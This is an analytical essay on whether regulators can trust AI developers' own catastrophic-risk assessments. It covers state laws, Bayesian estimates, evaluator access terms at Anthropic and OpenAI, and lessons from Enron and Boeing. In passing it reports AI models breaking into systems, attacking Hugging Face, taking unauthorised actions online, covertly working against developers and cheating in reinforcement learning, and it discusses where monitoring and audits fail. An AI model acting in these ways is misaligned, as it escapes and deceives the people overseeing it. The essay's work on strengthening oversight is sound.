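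AB 1405 is about the honesty and competence of auditors. From 2029, auditors in California must register before auditing the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not check systems they built, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or use anyone who worked on the same subject for the client in the past year. An earlier version, also reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not.

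In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products. Under AB 1405, an auditor must refuse work if such a relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The rule would apply here only if Accenture's evaluation counted as an audit of compliance with state law, and licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

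AB 1405 also requires auditors to report to the client on whether the client followed its own internal safety standards, which is again a question of compliance. More usefully, auditors must state in the report what they did not assess and where their evidence or access fell short. Only the client is entitled to the report, so outside readers may never learn about these gaps.

### The case for leaving discretion with developers

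Laws change slowly compared with AI models. SB 813 became law in September 2026, and the agency has nearly 16 months to publish its criteria. If major releases still arrive about every 110 days, as in the figures Gomez and colleagues cite, developers will release roughly four more generations in that time. A detailed standard could be out of date on the day it takes effect. A developer can revise its own framework in weeks, and sometimes it should, for example when a test has become so easy that every model passes it.

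Developers also see a model's new abilities before legislators do and know more about how their own safeguards work. A flexible law lets them respond to a threat that no statute mentions. A company that has to satisfy a fixed list of requirements may assign its best people to those requirements and neglect a danger that its own staff consider worse.

The state of the science is an even better reason for caution. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that broader evaluations of systems and groups of agents add more sources of error. A legislature that required today's tests would give official approval to weak evidence. California's legislators seem to have recognised this problem, since AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to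 the extent appropriate standards are available".

California's legislators also recognised how much SB 53 leaves to developers. The law's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Legislators may have been right to start by leaving this much to developers, because outsiders can compare the published frameworks, and legislators can write better rules once they have seen what several companies do.

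### The case against

Immature science also weakens the developer's own assessment. If nobody can measure a risk well, a developer's claim that the risk is low is as uncertain as a regulator's claim that it is high, but the developer makes money if people accept its claim. A similar incentive biased German banks' risk estimates, even though the banks had far better data than any AI developer has on catastrophes.

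If a law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to screening every conversation, including contractors', risks a penalty if it misses some, while one that promises "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to fault. The state laws limit this by listing subjects that every framework has to cover, but a developer can cover a subject in a few vague sentences. One would expect these incentives to produce the lack of binding provisions that Nathan Calvin complains of in Anthropic's second framework.

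The argument about speed is strongest against rules that specify particular tests or scores. A legislature can instead name a risk that every developer has to assess, require developers to look for other risks, and give a public body the power to run its own tests, as the EU has done. None of these rules becomes obsolete when a new model arrives. Public bodies need skilled staff to apply these rules, though, and a regulator without such staff may end up relying on the developer anyway.

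An outside standard such as the Code could omit a risk, just as a developer's own assessment could, and every developer that follows the Code's list would then miss that risk. The industry could also influence an American standard. Under SB 813, the working groups that help identify standards have to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors have some reason to expose each other's weaknesses, but they share an interest in standards that all of them can meet.

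## Which checks and conditions justify relying on a developer's assessment?

When a developer reports that the catastrophic risk from its new model is low, how much an overseer should change its opinion depends mostly on how often the developer would have said the same about a dangerous model.

### The value of a "low risk" report

Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds that the risk is low, after the report = odds before it × (chance of a "low" rating if the risk is low ÷ chance of a "low" rating if the risk is high)

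Suppose an overseer starts out 90% confident that the risk is low (odds of 9 to 1), and the developer would rate 95% of low-risk models "low" but also 60% of high-risk ones. A "low" rating then raises the odds to 9 × 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 14 to 1, so the overseer's confidence rises only to 93%. If outside checks cut the share of high-risk models rated "low" from 60% to 10%, the same rating raises the odds to about 86 to 1 and confidence to 99%.

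The same calculation is easier to follow for 1,000 models, of which 900 are low-risk and 100 are high-risk:

| Share of high-risk models rated "low" | Low-risk models rated "low" | High-risk models rated "low" | Confidence in a "low" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 855 | 60 | 93.4% |
| 30% | 855 | 30 | 96.6% |
| 10% | 855 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 855 | 1 | 99.9% |

Nobody has measured these rates for any AI developer, so the figures are only illustrative. They do show that an overseer gains most by reducing the number of dangerous models that pass. Stricter checks would probably also delay some safe models. If the developer then rated only 80% of the low-risk models "low", 135 more safe models would be delayed, which is a real drawback, but confidence in the third row would fall only slightly, to 98.6%.

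A developer can wrongly rate a model "low" for several reasons. Suppose the developer missed 20 of the 60 dangerous models in the first row because the hazard was not on its list, and 15 because its tests were faulty. For another 15, employees knew of a problem that never reached the report, and for the last 10, the company knowingly misstated the facts. An overseer that found every faulty test would still let 45 dangerous models through, and its confidence would be 95%. To let through only 10, it would need several kinds of check.

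### Checking the list and the tests

An overseer that writes its own list of risks before reading the developer's can catch hazards the developer left out. This check will miss any hazard that both overlooked, and it does not show whether the developer measured the listed hazards well. The list should also cover questions that developers have not addressed in public. Cotra observes that no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about loss of control.

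Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests catches a different set of errors. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reruns often reveal mistakes in how the developer carried out a test, biased scoring, and results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt or alters a setting.

Reruns can also expose selective reporting. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model correctly answers at least 60% of a set of dangerous questions, and the model's true rate is 62%. On a test of 100 questions, the model has about a 30% chance of scoring below 60. A developer that runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score has about a 66% chance of staying under the threshold. An overseer can check for this by rerunning the test and asking for the results of every run.

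An exact rerun repeats any flaw in the test's design. To catch those flaws, a reviewer has to ask whether the test measures the dangerous skill. For example, the Forum describes a hacking exercise that might test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving. But a reviewer who works from documents cannot see faults that appear only when the test runs. The documents also describe how the developer meant its safeguards to work, so a reviewer could have approved the design of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers without learning that they did not run on contractors' conversations.

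Evaluators often lack the access to do either job well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often have little time and limited access to the model and to information, which makes their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe levels of access, which would at least let readers see how much access an evaluator had.

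### Interviews and protected reporting

Employees often know about problems that are not in any report. Suppose 8 of the 200 people who work on a model know of a serious gap in its monitoring. An overseer that interviews 15 of the 200 at random has about a 47% chance of speaking to at least one of the eight. With 40 interviews, the chance rises to about 84%. If the company chooses the interviewees, the chance could be zero in either case.

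On 14 October, METR proposed terms that included private interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Interviews reveal only what people know and are willing to say, so an overseer still has to confirm the answers with records or tests.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research allows less than METR proposed. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others. The assessors also can't see employees' Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees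 help outside researchers because "they tell you what you're missing."

Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistaken remark published. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what an employee said, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it.

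A protected reporting channel lets employees raise problems at any time, including ones an interviewer never thought to ask about. It cannot reveal problems that nobody has noticed, and some reports will be wrong. Employees will use it only if it bypasses their managers, they believe they will keep their jobs, and they know which information they may share. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October gave its staff reasons to doubt that they would keep their jobs and that they knew what they could share.

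An overseer can check whether such a channel works by comparing employees' reports with later incidents. If a developer had ten incidents in a year and employees had reported none of the underlying problems, they either did not notice the problems or did not trust the channel. Confidential interviews after each incident could show which.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems. The evaluator can find records that nobody thought to put in a report and can follow up a strange result the same day. However, the evaluator will still miss whatever lies outside the permitted access, and may gradually adopt the staff's assumptions.

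In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
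| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None announced |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chemical and biological chapter, which METR did not cover, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

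Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

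CNA reports that customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion for privileged information could matter most after a serious incident, because companies often have lawyers lead the investigation, and METR might not be able to see what the lawyers wrote. METR has the right to object to a redaction, but readers still don't get the missing evidence. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research.

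These terms are better than those Anthropic sought shortly before, if Reuters' sources are right. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic says this description does not fit all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already worked with control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports. Still, both companies had publicly promised editorial freedom in September, so such a promise seems to mean little until the evaluator has a signed contract.

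### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. They differ considerably in scope:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the employees they talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
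| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | Six weeks; no published results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and it can also teach a model to succeed by cheating, so METR's subject is a sensible one. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also written in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

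The Transluce agreement has some good features. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit can ask for more access and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so directors will be able to read any criticism that OpenAI's managers remove from the public version.

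However, the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased at the time, and the ban would prevent Transluce from telling the public about a similar problem in another unreleased model. Developers were more open earlier in 2026, when METR tested the most capable internal models of four companies, including OpenAI, for its pilot and read the models' unedited reasoning.

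Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job. An overseer could learn a lot from these assessments about OpenAI's tests and models without learning whether the company kept its commitments.

OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessments so far are pilots. The agreed follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 is supposed to bring broader access, and a reasonable overseer would judge OpenAI by whether it does.

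### What a small team can cover

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that their procedures have been examined for decades. He thinks six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee gets.

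A simple calculation supports him. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after the break-ins of 2026, and the scan flagged 9.2 million. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day for 80 working days would read 48,000, or about half a percent of the flagged ones.

A random sample of 48,000 transcripts would still be very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If it contained no misbehaviour of a certain kind, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 16,000. But the sample would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any particular transcript among the 481 million, such as the record of a single break-in. To find such a transcript, the team has to know what to search for, or let AI systems do most of the reading.

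The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on AI in this way. They planned a two-day visit but spent six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

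A larger team would help, and so would a narrower question, such as whether a monitor runs on every kind of traffic. Six people can establish that, but they cannot establish in four months that nothing dangerous has happened anywhere in the company, and their report should not imply that they have.

### Penalties for misstatement

Checks work better if a company expects to pay for misleading the people who make them. A simple model of the incentive is:

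expected cost of a misstatement = chance of discovery × penalty

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by misstating a model's risk to release it earlier, and has a 20% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to remove the incentive. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, so the expected penalty would be $600,000. Outside checks would increase deterrence if they made discovery more likely, but even if discovery were certain, the developer would pay only $3 million in fines.

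Lawsuits and lost customers can cost far more. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These allegations concern OpenAI's conduct more than the accuracy of any risk report. But a company that expects to defend its safety record in court has a reason to report that record accurately.

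Penalties don't prevent honest mistakes, and they encourage developers to make vague claims that are hard to prove wrong. To limit this, a regulator could treat a vague answer to a specific question as no answer, and reduce the penalty for errors that a developer finds and corrects itself. Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in its own report, and it would be a mistake to punish a developer more heavily for such a disclosure than for saying nothing.

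### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, is the standard warning about conflicts of interest. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts and losses, and its employees destroyed Enron documents. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen gave up its American audit business in 2002.

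Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But the partners who handled the account depended on it for much of their own success. An evaluator's reputation is therefore weaker protection than it seems, because the people doing the work may care more about one client than is good for their organisation.

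In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of the board, rather than the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. At AI companies, managers still generally choose the evaluators. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but one of them is Faculty, the AI business of Accenture, which also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work.

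Transluce, like METR, takes no payment for its assessment, but both need access that a company can withdraw. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on Hugging Face, but they stood by its findings.

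After a reader of his essay compared AI assessors to Andersen, Buck Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning. He added that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be a setback but would not threaten its existence. This makes Redwood better placed to criticise developers, though an organisation with no access would have less information on which to base its criticism.

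The choice of evaluator matters even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators would catch 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of a developer's wrong "low" ratings. An evaluator chosen at random would catch 70% on average, leaving 18 of the 60 dangerous models rated "low". If the developer picked the least demanding evaluator, 30 would still be rated "low". The developer might do this unintentionally, because the least demanding evaluator may seem the easiest to work with.

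One remedy would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the evaluators. A developer could still object to a particular person on security grounds, but it could not pick the evaluator it preferred. This would work only if the body had several qualified evaluators to choose from, and developers' fear of leaks may make that harder. Developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but also prevent the people best able to compare two companies from doing so.

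### Audits, evidence and public inspection

People who want more outside scrutiny disagree about what it should consist of. Brundage and colleagues want deeper audits, in which auditors see more of the company's private information and take less of what it says on trust. The public would see the auditors' conclusions but not the confidential evidence behind them.

Cotra thinks this is premature, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. Developers' claims about that risk are too vague to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants outsiders to work more like scientists, by forming their own hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would then have to trust the outsiders' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult questions.

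She sees three benefits in this. Developers could learn from each other's methods in enough detail to copy them, which they can rarely do in private because they are competitors. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards. And readers could tell a good evaluator from a friendly or incompetent one, which they cannot do from a verdict alone. The last benefit is relevant to Andersen's failure, since investors could not judge its audits until Enron collapsed.

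The main objection to Cotra's approach is that developers will show outsiders less if they expect it to be published. Her organisation, METR, had to leave out much of its best evidence in November. She accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, and notes that even the Hugging Face report left out the investigators' prompts and code. A sensible division of the work is to audit claims that are already precise, such as which traffic a monitor covers, and to publish research on the questions that nobody can yet state precisely. However, the same few people are qualified to do both, so verifying a developer's claims leaves them less time to find out whether those were the right claims.

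The Frontier Model Forum takes a more limited view, in which outside assessment complements a developer's internal work but does not replace it. Developers would decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. The Forum suggests that a targeted check may be enough when a model is far from a dangerous threshold, with independent tests as it gets closer. This would make good use of scarce evaluators, but an outsider should first measure how far the model is from the threshold. If the developer alone judges that distance, a model whose risk it underestimates will also get the lightest check.

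Stein and colleagues, who compared auditing across nine industries, would have public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests. Of the four positions, theirs deals best with the problem of who chooses the evaluator, because a public body with legal powers does not need the developer's invitation. Public bodies can also have the necessary skill, since the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5's unauthorised actions on the live internet in its own test. However, legal powers do not guarantee a sound decision, as the FAA had them and still approved the 737 MAX.

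### Conditions for reliance

These arguments and cases suggest five conditions under which an overseer could reasonably accept a developer's claim:

- an outsider can check the claim
- errors come to light before they cause a disaster
- the developer did not write the list of risks alone
- misstatement is costly
- the safety margin is wide enough to absorb a large error

The table compares them with three claims from earlier in the subject's history:

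| Condition | Banks' estimates of trading losses, 2002–2013 | Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS | Anthropic's claim that its misalignment threat modelling is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Yes, against daily results | Yes, in a simulator | Only partly |
| Errors surface early | Usually | No, except in a test that Boeing did not disclose | Some do, as smaller incidents |
| Shared list of risks | Yes, regulators set what banks had to cover | Partly: regulators defined the ratings, but Boeing chose one | No, Anthropic wrote it and outsiders reviewed it |
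| Costly misstatement | Somewhat, since capital requirements rose with breaches | Yes, but only after the crashes | Not very, under American state law |
| Wide margin | Yes, regulators multiplied the estimate by at least three | No, pilots had about four seconds to react | Unknown |

The banks met most of the conditions, yet their estimates were still biased and failed most often in the financial crisis. The conditions make it more likely that someone will notice an error in a developer's claim in time, and make the error less harmful if nobody does, but they do not make the claim correct.

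The Boeing case shows that the first condition is too weak, because outsiders could have checked Boeing's assumption but did not. An overseer should therefore rely on a claim only if someone independent has checked it, or has checked a fair sample of similar claims from the same developer. This rule might lead overseers to concentrate on whatever is easy to check. They can avoid this by stating which important claims nobody has checked and giving those no credit.

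Boeing also lost more than $20 billion, but too late to protect the passengers. A penalty prevents errors only if the people making the decision expect it and will bear some of it themselves. Even then, it does not help if they sincerely believe they are right.

Early warning is the hardest condition for AI developers to meet. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the earliest of its models' break-ins. A developer with roughly 110 days between major releases could bring out two more generations of models in that time. Shlegeris adds that the current risks will probably be inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, so an overseer might see years of harmless errors followed by very little warning. To prepare, the overseer would have to assess whether a developer is on track to handle future risks, which requires much more contentious assumptions about what those risks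 will be.

Requiring that the list of hazards be written with outsiders is a modest condition by comparison, and the EU's Code already meets it in part. Such a list does not protect against a hazard that everyone has missed, so an overseer also has to look at the margin.

The margin is the factor by which a developer's estimate could be wrong without changing the decision. If society will accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the developer estimates 1 in 2,000, the margin is a factor of two. If the developer estimates 1 in 100,000, the margin is a factor of 100. OpenAI's worst forecast of a common and harmless misbehaviour was 21 times too low, even though its researchers had real conversations to work from. Estimates of a catastrophe have no such data behind them, so it would be rash to assume they are more accurate.

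Margins can also shrink quickly. A model that is a year away from a dangerous ability at the old pace of progress is only six months away if that pace has doubled, and METR estimates that it has nearly doubled at Anthropic. A developer's statement that its model is well below a threshold should therefore be valid only for a limited time, and for less time if progress speeds up. An overseer can measure this margin fairly well when the ability is specific. If a model solves 2% of the steps that a dangerous task requires, and outside evaluators with good tools cannot raise that much, the model would still be unable to do the task even if the developer's estimate were badly wrong.
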